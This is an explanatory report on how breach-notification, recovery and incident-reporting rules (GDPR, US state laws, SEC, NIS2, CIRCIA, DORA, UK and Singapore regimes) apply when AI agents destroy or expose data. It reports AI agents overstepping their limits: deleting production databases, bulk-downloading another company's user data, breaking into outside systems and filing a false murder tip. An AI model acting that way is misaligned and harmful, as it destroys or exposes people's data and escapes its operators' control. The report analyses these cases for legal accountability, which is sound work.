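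An AI agent that accidentally deletes personal data has probably caused a personal data breach under the GDPR, even if it used a valid credential. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Under its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), accidental deletion is an "availability breach", and a security incident can come from a company's own internal processing, with no attacker involved. A temporary loss of data also counts, unless it results from planned maintenance. The guidelines do not bind courts, but a company that ignored them would have to defend its position to the authorities that can fine it.

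The GDPR divides breach-notification duties between the *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

- The controller notifies the national authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It does not have to if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.
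- The processor tells the controller without undue delay. It has no fixed number of hours, and it does not assess the risk first.
- The controller tells the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.
- The controller keeps a record of every breach, including those it does not have to report.

A controller that takes longer than 72 hours to notify has to give reasons, and it can send the details in stages. A controller that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

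### A deleted booking database, with dates

Suppose the GDPR applies to a company that takes bookings online. The company is the controller of its customers' names, phone numbers and bookings, and the cloud host that stores the database is its processor. The company's AI agent is a tool and has no legal role of its own. At 14:40 on Tuesday 10 November 2026, the agent deletes the database, and staff notice at 15:10.

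According to the EDPB, a controller is "aware" once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may first investigate briefly, but a missing database leaves little to investigate, so the company is probably aware at 15:10. The EDPB counts the hours under a 1971 EU regulation, which excludes the hour in which the event occurs. The 72 hours therefore run from 16:00 on Tuesday to 16:00 on Friday 13 November. Weekends count, but the regulation also requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days, so a company that notices a breach on a Friday might have slightly longer.

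Whether the company has to notify anyone depends on what the loss does to its customers.

| What the loss does | Authority | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| The company restores the database by 19:30, and a few people have to book a haircut again | No notice; the company records the breach internally | No notice |
| No backup turns up, and people arrive to collect cars that the company has no record of | Notice by 16:00 on Friday | Notice if serious harm is likely, for example to stranded travellers |
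| The bookings are hospital appointments, and the hospital has to cancel operations | Notice by 16:00 on Friday | Notice as soon as possible |

In the EDPB's examples, a media company that cannot send its newsletter for several hours probably has nothing to report, while a hospital that temporarily loses access to critical patient data may put lives at risk.

On Friday the company may still not know whether the data is permanently lost, and therefore which row of the table applies. PocketOS waited about two days for its missing data. The EDPB notes that a surviving copy can affect whether the controller has to notify, although its example is a copy held by the controller. If the host holds the surviving copy, the controller needs the host to tell it that the copy exists.

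Under the GDPR, the contract between a controller and its processor must oblige the processor to help the controller meet its security and breach-notification duties, taking into account the information the processor has. A customer could therefore argue that its host must say whether a disaster backup survives, early enough to be useful before the 72-hour notification deadline. The argument is fairly strong if a support employee can look up the answer, and weaker if finding out would take days of engineering work. None of the cloud contracts discussed earlier gives customers such a clear basis for the demand.

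The processor's duty to notify is less useful when a customer's agent deletes a database. The duty assumes that the processor may discover a breach before the controller does, but here the host has carried out a valid command and has no reason to think anything is wrong until the customer complains. The duty matters more if the host's built-in agent does the damage, because the host may then notice first.

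An incident may also involve more than two parties. PocketOS kept records for car-rental firms, so if the GDPR had applied, those firms would probably have been the controllers, PocketOS their processor, and Railway a further processor for PocketOS. PocketOS would have had to inform every firm, and each firm would have had its own 72-hour reporting deadline. A firm informed at 09:30 on Saturday 25 April would have had until 10:00 on Tuesday 28 April. The data came back on Sunday, so some firms might have had only a weekend of lost bookings to report.

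### A duty to restore data, without a deadline

Article 32 of the GDPR includes recovery in its general security duty. Controllers and processors must take security measures appropriate to the risk. Where appropriate, these include the ability to restore access to personal data "in a timely manner" after a physical or technical incident, and a process for regularly testing whether the measures work.

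This duty applies to the host as well as its customer. A contract can decide which of them pays for lost data, but it cannot stop an authority from fining either of them for poor security. A host that offers optional backups could reasonably argue that the customer should have used them, provided the backups survive the deletion of the database. If they disappear along with it, as happened from PocketOS's point of view, the host has given the customer little ability to restore anything.

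The regulation does not define "timely" in hours, and a single number would be hard to justify for a law that covers both hospitals and hobby clubs. The risk to people gives some guidance, since a hospital plainly needs its records back within hours. But a customer cannot tell from Article 32 when its host must finish restoring data, or even reply. The article also concerns the ability to restore data more than the outcome in a particular case, so a company that tests its backups properly and still loses data may have complied.

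Another part of the article requires controllers and processors to ensure that any "natural person" with access to personal data under their authority uses it only on the controller's instructions. An agent is not a natural person, so this rule does not apply when an agent exceeds its instructions. Those cases have to be handled under the general duty to take appropriate measures. An authority could reasonably find that a company failed in that duty if it left an account-wide token in a file its agent could read.

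### Why a deletion may trigger nothing in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) notes that every state requires firms to tell people about data breaches. However, most of these laws apply only when someone accesses or acquires the data without authority. California defines a breach as an unauthorised acquisition of computerised data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. New York's definition also includes unauthorised access.

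An agent that deletes its own operator's database does not give the data to anyone else. Deletion harms the "integrity" of the data in an ordinary sense, but California's definition still requires that someone acquire the data. The state laws also tend to cover only certain kinds of information, such as a name together with a Social Security number, a driving-licence number or bank details. The booking company would therefore probably not have to notify its American customers under these laws, even if it had lost every booking permanently.

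The answer changes if a stranger's agent copies the data. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a company that Anthropic has not named. If that data included the kinds of information listed in breach-notification laws, the company would probably have had to tell its users. California and New York require notice within 30 days of discovery. If the company discovered the breach through Anthropic's notice of 27 July, it would have had until 26 August. These laws place the duty on the business that held the data, not on the party that took it.

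Public companies have a further duty to their investors. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. If the booking company were listed in the United States and decided on Monday 16 November that the loss was material, it would have to disclose the incident by Friday 20 November.

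The SEC's rule defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. This probably covers an agent's accidental deletion of a database it had permission to use. When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that an accidental occurrence is unauthorised even without malicious activity. Its example was an exposure of customer data rather than a deletion, but the definition expressly includes availability. The rule also covers systems that a company uses but does not own, so keeping the database with a cloud host would not change the result.

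The materiality requirement excludes most cases. A large retailer that loses a day of orders may have nothing to disclose, and the rule does not apply to small private companies. The definition also covers only the reporting company's own systems. In a test, a model from Meta, a listed company, breached an outside company's systems. Harm to that company would not by itself require Meta to report under this rule.

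### NIS2 and the thresholds for cloud providers

The EU's NIS2 Directive, which member states implement through their own laws, applies to organisations in important sectors, including cloud computing. A provider must send the national authority or cyber-response team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a *significant* incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within one month of that notification. Where appropriate, it must also tell, without undue delay, the customers whose service is likely to suffer.

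If the booking company's host had a significant incident and became aware of it at 15:10 on Tuesday 10 November, its early warning would be due on Wednesday, its notification on Friday and its final report in mid-December. But an EU regulation of 2024 sets thresholds for cloud providers that a single deleted database will rarely reach. An incident is significant if, for example:

- a cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes;
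- for more than an hour, a service has limited availability for more than 5% of its EU users or more than one million of them, whichever is smaller;
- a suspected malicious act compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data;
- a compromise of data from any cause affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than one million, whichever is smaller;
- the provider directly loses more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.

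When a customer's agent deletes that customer's database, the cloud service keeps running, only one customer is affected, and nobody suspects malice. Even an incident that affects many customers might not qualify. Railway has about three million users. If one million of them were in the EU, the 5% threshold would be 50,000 users. A faulty agent that deleted the databases of 500 customers in one afternoon would affect a hundredth of that number, although the incident might still meet one of the other criteria.

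Percentage thresholds make sense for a law meant to protect services that a whole economy uses. The loss of one small firm's bookings has little effect on the wider economy, and an authority would learn little from most reports of mistaken deletions. But because of these thresholds, NIS2 cannot serve as a recovery or notification law for individual customers.

Some providers are also too small for NIS2. The directive generally excludes companies with fewer than 50 staff, unless both their turnover and their balance sheet exceed €10 million. Railway has about 35 people, so whether the directive covers it would depend on its finances.

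An incident caused by a stranger's agent is more likely to meet a reporting threshold, because the victim has good reason to suspect malice. Hugging Face thought at first that an attacker was using an AI agent against it. A cloud provider in that position would have to send its early warning without knowing whose agent it was. If the operator came forward a week later, the provider could correct the account in its final report. The operator would have reported nothing under NIS2 unless its own service had suffered a significant incident.

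Since September 2026, some software makers have had similar deadlines under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The duty applies to security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and to severe incidents that affect a product's security. A coding agent that customers install could be covered, but if it uses a valid token to delete the wrong database, that probably doesn't count as either.

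These laws overlap. The privacy lawyer Chatzitheodorou warns in *Four clocks, one incident* that one incident may now start four EU notification periods for some healthcare companies. Chatzitheodorou worries less about the deadlines than about the first report, because authorities may check every later statement against it. This risk is greater for agent incidents because the cause can take weeks to establish, as Anthropic's revised account of its break-ins showed. A company that has to report within 24 hours should state what its systems recorded and explain the agent's reasons later.

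### Rules that may change soon

The United States is close to having a broad reporting rule for critical infrastructure. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, and held public meetings in June 2026 to gather more feedback, as Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) describe in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*.

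CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have to report qualifying incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though anyone may do so voluntarily. Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal rules.

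It is unclear whether CIRCIA will cover incidents caused by an operator's own agent. The underlying statute defines an incident as an event that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority". A company could argue that its agent had lawful authority because the company had issued the credential. CISA could answer that permission to use a database does not include permission to destroy it by mistake. The final rule may settle this, but for now a hospital or power company cannot safely assume that a valid credential puts an event outside CIRCIA.

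The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would relax the GDPR's breach-notification rules. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority, and would have to do so only when the risk to people is high, according to *The EU's digital omnibus* by the law firm CMS. They would report through a single EU entry point, which would pass the information to the authorities responsible under the GDPR, NIS2 and other laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls this principle "report once, share many".

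None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It includes a new approach to incident reporting, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A Council agenda from the earlier talks mentioned a national entry point, so the final system may be less centralised than the Commission wanted. The EU institutions will negotiate with each other next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Meanwhile, the 72-hour deadline still applies.

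The higher threshold would affect the booking company much more than the extra day, which would only move its deadline from Friday to Saturday afternoon. Losing a booking database often creates some risk for customers but not a high one, so the authority would no longer be told about many deletions that companies must report today. There is a good case for raising the threshold, because authorities that receive fewer minor reports have more time for serious ones. The EU's data-protection authorities supported both changes in February 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, a summary by the security company Bright Defense. But with a higher threshold, authorities would also lose one of the few official sources of information on how often agents destroy personal data.

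### When the operator does not know

All of these laws start the clock when someone knows, believes or decides something.

| Law | What starts the clock | Main deadline | Operator's agent deletes its own data | Stranger's agent breaks in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller becomes aware | 72 hours | Report unless a risk to people is unlikely | The victim reports |
| US state breach laws | The business discovers the breach | 30 days in California and New York | Usually no report | The victim reports if the agent obtained listed kinds of data |
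| SEC rule | The company decides the incident is material | 4 business days | Probably a report, if material | The victim reports, if listed and the incident is material |
| NIS2, for cloud providers | The provider becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Rarely a report | The victim reports, if the incident is significant |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force | The organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Unclear | The victim reports, if the rule covers it |

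The last column shows the main problem for an outsider. Suppose that the agent of the lab that reviews its transcripts twice a year broke into a European company's customer database on 1 March. The lab finds the break-in on 30 June and tells the company that day. The company needs no further investigation and notifies its authority on 3 July, within the 72 hours allowed. By then its customers' data has been exposed for 124 days, although nobody has missed a notification deadline.

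The GDPR comes close to requiring companies to look for breaches. The EDPB reads it as requiring controllers to ensure they become aware of breaches in good time, and considers the ability to detect them an essential part of security. A controller that fails to act promptly on a warning may count as having failed to notify, even if it was never certain that a breach had occurred. A company that deliberately avoids checking its systems can therefore break the GDPR before any 72-hour notification period begins.

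But this duty covers only the personal data for which the company is responsible, so it does not require an AI lab to search its transcripts for damage to other people's systems. In the example, the authority could ask the victim why its monitoring had missed the intrusion for four months. It would have no basis under the breach rules to ask the operator the same question, although the operator had a record of every command.

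The operator arguably becomes a controller too, once its transcripts contain the victim's customer data. It would then have to protect that copy and notify an authority if it leaked, but these duties don't clearly require it to report how it obtained the data. In an EDPB example, an outsider accidentally receives a company's customer data and tells the company, which makes the company aware of the breach and starts its deadline for notifying the authority. Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR, which impose duties on controllers and processors, would not have required the outsider to tell the company.

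The false murder tip in Philadelphia is even harder to fit into these laws, because Claude Haiku 4.5 used a public form, as any visitor could. Even if Anthropic had discovered the tip immediately, that would probably not have triggered any of the five duties in the table.

Solving this would take more than small wording changes. If lawmakers want the operator to tell an outsider, they must explicitly give the operator that duty. If they want the notice to arrive early, they must also set a deadline for the operator to check what its agents have done, because a shorter deadline after awareness would not have made the notice in the example arrive any earlier.

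### Whether notification laws reduce harm

Supporters of notification laws expect them to help people protect themselves after a breach, for example by changing a password or watching their bank account. They also expect the laws to give companies a reason to spend more on security, because companies would expect customers to find out about their failures. The security expert Bruce Schneier describes this second effect in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* as making companies face the true cost of breaches.

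The best-known test of these effects is Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011). American states adopted their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states with a law and states still without one. Using reports that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

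That is a modest effect. Romanosky and colleagues note that corporate breaches caused up to 35% of known identity thefts, so reducing those thefts by 6.1% would lower the total by at most about 2%. In a state with 10,000 identity thefts a year, the law would prevent at most about 200.

The result was also sensitive to the data. An earlier version of the study, covering 2002 to 2007, found an average reduction of only 2%, according to Schneier. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes the researchers' conclusion at the time that the effect was not statistically significant. Consumer reports are also an imperfect measure of identity theft. People notified of a breach may be more likely to check for fraud and report it, so a law could increase reported theft while reducing actual theft, and look less effective than it was.

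Later researchers have not agreed on an answer, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* calls the question "far from settled". In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari argues that earlier scholars lumped together laws with important differences. Some laws require notice to regulators as well as consumers, some let consumers sue, and they differ in how likely harm must be before a company has to notify anyone. Using FTC reports since 2000, Kesari compares each state that adopts a law with a weighted mix of other states that had similar earlier trends, and looks at how the two diverge, a method called *synthetic control*. The aim is to find out which kinds of law work, since an average over all of them could hide a useful law among several useless ones.

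These studies are limited evidence about agents because they measure identity theft, which requires someone to obtain and misuse personal data. Deleting a booking database causes a different kind of harm, and a consumer who is notified usually can't do much except book again. The studies' modest results are a reason to doubt that sending consumers more letters would help much after a deletion.

Notifying an organisation whose systems an agent has entered is more likely to help, because the organisation can act before its logs and backups expire. This argument is based on how recovery works, and the studies of state laws do not test it.

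## Recovery and reporting rules for banks and their suppliers

Breach-notification laws rarely set a deadline for restoring data. Banks face stricter rules because a bank that cannot process payments for a day leaves its customers and other banks short of money. Financial regulators require banks to set a recovery deadline for each service in advance, test whether they can meet it, and report serious failures within hours.

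In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, trading venues, crypto-asset firms and most other financial companies. Its text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, covers recovery, reporting and the contracts these firms sign with technology suppliers.

### Recovery targets and backups

Under DORA, each firm sets its own RTO and RPO for each function, and most firms have no prescribed number of hours to meet. The firm has to consider how critical the function is and how its failure would affect the market. A bank might allow two hours to restore card payments and three days to restore staff training records. A supplementary regulation, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, requires firms to plan for recovery within both targets. The bank's board approves the recovery plans, and supervisors can ask to see them, so the bank may have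 to justify its targets.

Central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, have less freedom. They must be able to recover every transaction as it stood at the moment of the disruption, which means a recovery point objective (RPO) of zero, and still complete settlement on the scheduled date.

The rules on backups are more specific:

- The firm decides which data to back up and how often, according to how important or confidential the data is.
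- When it restores data on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the original ones.
- It tests its backups periodically and its recovery plans at least once a year.
- After a recovery it checks that the data is correct, including any data it has rebuilt from outside sources.

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club lost access to their current backups along with the data, and would have failed several of these requirements. A proper test would probably have exposed the problem. The last requirement would also apply to a bank that rebuilt its records from a payment processor's data, as PocketOS's customers did. The separation rule covers only restoration on the firm's own systems, so a bank that leaves its backups with a cloud host depends more on its contract with that host.

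### When an incident is "major"

DORA defines an incident as an event, or a series of linked events, that the firm did not plan, that compromises the security of its systems, and that harms its data or services. The definition does not mention the cause. Firms already report ordinary malfunctions under it, so damage by an agent with a valid credential could also count, though a bank might object that the agent did not compromise "security". System failures caused half of the incidents in the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the EU's three regulators for banking, insurance and financial markets.

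Firms have to report only *major* incidents. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a major incident must affect a critical service. It must also either involve successful malicious access that could lead to data losses, or meet at least two of six thresholds:

| Criterion | Examples of what meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions |
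| Reputation | Media coverage, or repeated complaints from different clients |
| Duration | An incident of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours' downtime in a service that supports a critical function |
| Geography | Effects in two or more EU countries |
| Data | Lost, false or exposed data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to comply with the law |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

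Most firms must also treat two or more incidents as one major incident if they occur within six months, have the same apparent cause and together meet the criteria. The rule is useful for agents, which may repeat an uncorrected error. If an agent disrupted 6% of a day's payments in March and another 6% in May, each incident would fall below the transaction threshold, but the bank would have to assess the two together.

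The rule on malicious access is harder to apply to a stranger's agent, because the access might not be malicious if, for example, an AI lab's test model broke into a bank by accident. As under NIS2, the bank would have good reason to report the incident if it suspected malice, and it could use the forms to reclassify the incident later.

### A corrupted payments ledger, hour by hour

Suppose a bank processes 400,000 payments over a ten-hour day, or 40,000 an hour. At 09:00 on Tuesday 10 November 2026, its agent begins writing wrong balances to the payments ledger. Staff notice at 09:05 and stop all payments. By then, the bank has processed about 3,300 payments on the corrupted ledger.

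Wrong and delayed payments together pass 10% of the daily average just after 10:00. The damaged data also harms the bank's business, so the incident meets two thresholds. Staff classify it as major at 11:00, almost an hour after they could have.

The bank might dispute that the incident meets the data threshold, because the regulation describes a loss of integrity as a "non-authorised modification" and the agent had permission to edit the ledger. This argument would help the bank little, because data it cannot use also counts as a loss of availability, and five minutes after the classification the service will have been down for two hours anyway.

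The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines.

| Report | Time limit | Due in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | Four hours after classification and no later than 24 hours after awareness | Tuesday 15:00 (the 24-hour limit would be Wednesday 09:05) |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the bank submits the initial notification | Friday 13 November, 15:00, if the first report went in at 15:00 |
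| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | Sunday 13 December, which the rules extend to noon on Monday 14 December |

Banks get the weekend extension only for the final report. If the same incident happened on a Wednesday, the intermediate report would be due on Saturday afternoon.

Slow classification can push the first report past the 24-hour limit, much as slow detection delays reporting under the GDPR. If a bank needs 30 hours to recognise that an incident is major, it has four more hours from that point to report it.

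In a short initial notification, the bank describes the incident, how it found out, which thresholds the incident met and which countries are affected. It gives the origin only if known, and explains the root cause in the final report. That order suits agent incidents, because their causes often take longest to establish. If the incident affects clients' financial interests, the bank must also tell them about it without undue delay and describe what it has done to limit the harm.

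To recover, the bank can restore the ledger to its state just before 09:00, replay the legitimate payments and check the 3,300 payments it processed using false balances. A standby site that copies every change immediately would not help, because it would have copied the false balances too. If payments resume at 13:30, four and a half hours after the corruption began, whether that is acceptable under DORA depends on the target the bank set for itself.

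### What banks must put in supplier contracts

A bank that keeps its ledger on a cloud service can't recover without the supplier, so DORA also regulates the contract between them. Every contract for digital services must describe the service levels and guarantee that the bank can get its data back if the supplier fails or the contract ends. The supplier must agree to help with incidents related to its service, either free of charge or at a price agreed in advance. It must also cooperate with the bank's regulators.

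If the service supports a critical function, the contract must also set precise performance targets and require the supplier to test its contingency plans and warn the bank of developments that could seriously affect the service. It must give the bank the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a transition period if the bank decides to leave.

The clause on help comes closest to what PocketOS and Grigorev needed. It applies regardless of who was at fault, so a bank whose own agent had deleted a database could reasonably ask its host to look for a surviving copy. The bank would also know the price beforehand, whereas Grigorev had to upgrade his support plan first.

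DORA does not define "assistance" or set a deadline for it, so a bank that wants an answer within two hours has to negotiate that deadline. The regulation requires performance targets to be precise, but it does not expressly require a target for restoring deleted data. A contract that promised only a percentage of uptime might satisfy the wording and still leave the bank with no recovery deadline.

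Contracts for AI agents probably have to include these clauses too. DORA covers digital services that a company provides to users on an ongoing basis through its computer systems, and a hosted model or coding agent fits that description. A small host or AI company can reject the terms, but a bank that complies with DORA could not then use its service.

### Direct oversight of the largest suppliers

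The ESAs designate a supplier as *critical* if its failure would disrupt many financial firms and those firms could not easily replace it. They designated the first 19 in 2025, according to Finance Magnates' *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*. The list included the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft (National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on it.

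One of the three ESAs then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It assesses the supplier's practices, including its recovery plans and how promptly it tells banks about serious incidents. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

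A supplier does not face the penalty for rejecting a recommendation. However, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of its service. That is a serious threat to a supplier with many banking customers, but regulators may hesitate to carry it out if the banks have no alternative supplier.

The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. Its rules date from January 2025 but bind only companies that the Treasury has designated (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The first four were AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and three regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), began overseeing them on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The Treasury added five more in November, bringing the total to nine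 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Designated companies must follow six fundamental rules (Pinsent Masons, *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*) and carry out resilience tests and regular self-assessments (Tech Monitor).

### How other regimes would treat the same ledger

**United Kingdom.** British firms identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, which is the most disruption the firm may allow. Since the end of March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. An impact tolerance applies to the service customers receive, whereas a recovery time objective (RTO) usually applies to a system. A bank whose ledger was down might therefore stay within its tolerance if it could make urgent payments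 by another route. Restoring the ledger quickly would not end the disruption if the balances were still wrong.

New UK reporting rules start on 18 March 2027. The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) requires a firm to report an incident that it reasonably believes poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers, to the soundness of the firm or others, or to the market. The first report is due within 24 hours of the firm deciding that the incident meets this test, and larger firms must finalise it within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 in exceptional circumstances. Firms that provide payment services, including banks, keep their existing deadline of four hours from detection.

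Around 43% of the 65 respondents who commented on the proposed thresholds disagreed with them, and some asked for numerical ones like DORA's. The FCA refused because no single set of numbers would suit firms of such different sizes. That is reasonable for banks, which have experienced compliance staff and a supervisor they can call. A small web host with neither would probably find a clear number easier to follow.

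*Operational resilience* (2026), guidance from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, contains an example very close to the corrupted ledger. A technology analyst uploads the wrong payment file, an automatic check misses the error, and the bank sends money to the wrong places. The bank would have the same reporting duty if an AI agent had uploaded the file.

However, both regulators exclude near misses. If an agent deletes a customer database and staff restore it before any customer is affected, the firm does not have to report the incident under these rules. This reduces paperwork but leaves regulators without reports of cases in which a safeguard worked.

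**Singapore.** The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, requires a bank to be able to restore each critical system within four hours. Unscheduled downtime that affects the bank's operations or customers may not total more than four hours for each critical system in any 12 months. The bank must also notify MAS within an hour of discovering a serious incident.

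Four hours a year is close to the downtime AWS allows for a database with a standby, since its promise of 99.95% monthly uptime permits about four hours and 20 minutes over a year. If AWS misses that target, it pays a service credit, whereas MAS can restrict a bank's business. After repeated outages at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS barred it in November 2023 from making non-essential IT changes for six months.

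**Market infrastructure.** Under international standards from 2012, the payment and settlement systems that banks depend on should be designed to resume within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme circumstances. Guidance from 2016 extends the two-hour aim to cyber incidents while telling operators to use judgement, so that a quick restart does not make things worse. This caution is important when a ledger is corrupted, because a system that resumes on time with false balances will spread the errors to every bank connected to it.

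Such a standard does not guarantee the result. On 27 February 2025, a storage component failed in the euro area's central payment systems. The ESAs report that T2, which settles large payments between banks, was unavailable for about ten hours. The operators had a secondary site, but they had to switch to it and check the data thoroughly before resuming. The failure delayed some salaries and pensions.

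**United States.** Under a rule that federal regulators adopted in 2021, a bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. The rule defines an incident by actual harm to systems or information, so the bank would not need to find an attacker. The rule sets no recovery deadline. It also directly requires companies that provide certain services to banks to notify affected bank customers as soon as possible if an incident has disrupted those services, or is likely to disrupt them, for four hours or more.

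Like the GDPR's duty on processors, this helps when a fault at the host takes down a bank's service, but it helps much less when the bank's own agent deletes data.

| Regime | Limit on recovery | Payments resume at 13:30 | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (DORA) | The bank's own target | Depends on the target | Tuesday 15:00 |
| UK | The bank's own impact tolerance | Depends on the tolerance | Tuesday 13:05, as a payment incident |
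| Singapore | Four hours per recovery and four hours of downtime a year | Misses both limits | Tuesday 10:05, if the severity is clear at once |
| Market infrastructure standards | Designed for two hours, with settlement the same day | Misses the two-hour aim but may settle that day | No deadline in the standards |
| US 36-hour rule | None | Not applicable | Wednesday 23:00 |

Reporting deadlines are separate from recovery targets. Singapore requires the first report soonest, but a firm in the EU or the UK could choose a stricter recovery target than Singapore's four hours. Early notice mainly helps the regulator see whether other banks have the same problem and warn them, and doesn't restore anything by itself.

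### The first year of DORA reports

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, an average of 282 a month, or 0.18 a year for each firm that DORA covers. The real total was probably nearer 4,000, because the ESAs left out the roughly 15% of notified incidents that had no final report by 5 February 2026. Banks accounted for more than 60% of the total.

About half of the incidents involved a system failure, 32% an external event, 19% a process failure and 12% human error. These shares overlap because firms can select several root causes for one incident. The ESAs classify only 10% as cybersecurity incidents and take the low figure as a sign that defences are working. That may be right, but firms may also have missed or mislabelled some attacks, and the ESAs acknowledge that reporting practices still vary.

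Suppliers and other outside companies caused 29% of the incidents. This probably overstates the number of separate failures, since many small banks share a supplier and each has to report the same fault. The figure still supports DORA's focus on contracts, because a bank with good backups of its own can lose service when its supplier fails.

Most incidents did limited harm. Nearly 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, and only 30 affected more than a million transactions. The financial data is much poorer. About 40% of the reports gave no costs, and some firms entered a date in the field for the amount recovered.

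The data shows that thousands of firms can report under one set of rules, although the quality of the reports is uneven. It is not enough to judge whether DORA makes recovery faster, because the ESAs do not publish typical recovery times and 2025 was the first year, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

It also doesn't show how many incidents involved agents. The form offers five broad root causes: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. If an agent corrupted a ledger, one bank might report a system failure, while another might report human error because an employee gave the agent too much access. Without a separate field for the technology involved, supervisors could not reliably count both cases as agent incidents.

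### What supervisors have said about agents

Supervisors have mostly treated agents as a new source of familiar risks. In its December 2025 annual oversight report, the US brokerage regulator FINRA warned firms that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and that their long chains of steps can be hard to trace afterwards. FINRA suggested human checks, limits on what agents can do, and ways to track their actions. These suggestions fit the PocketOS case well, but FINRA offered them as points to consider and set no deadlines.

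In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on managing AI risk, which would cover how financial firms govern and control their AI, including agents, before and during use. Singapore's limits on downtime already apply to outages caused by an agent.

The incident-reporting documents of 2026 contain much less about AI. The ESAs mention highly capable AI tools only as a reason for firms to keep their cybersecurity strong. The FCA cites suppliers' current use of AI to deliver their services as one reason for collecting better data on which suppliers firms depend on. Neither discusses cases where a firm's own AI agent uses a valid credential and damages data.

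Regulators probably did not write a separate duty for agents because the existing reporting duties already cover such an event, though the omission could be an oversight. A special category for agents could slow a bank down, because staff would have to establish that an agent was responsible before they knew which rule applied. In the ledger example, they would have had to do that while 40,000 payments an hour were piling up.

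### Whether general platforms could follow the same rules

The main lesson for other platforms is that a recovery rule can apply regardless of the cause. A customer whose database has disappeared needs the same backup whether an agent, an employee or a failed disk was responsible. Other platforms could also easily adopt the supplier's promise to help during an incident at a known price, and tested backups that survive the deletion of the original.

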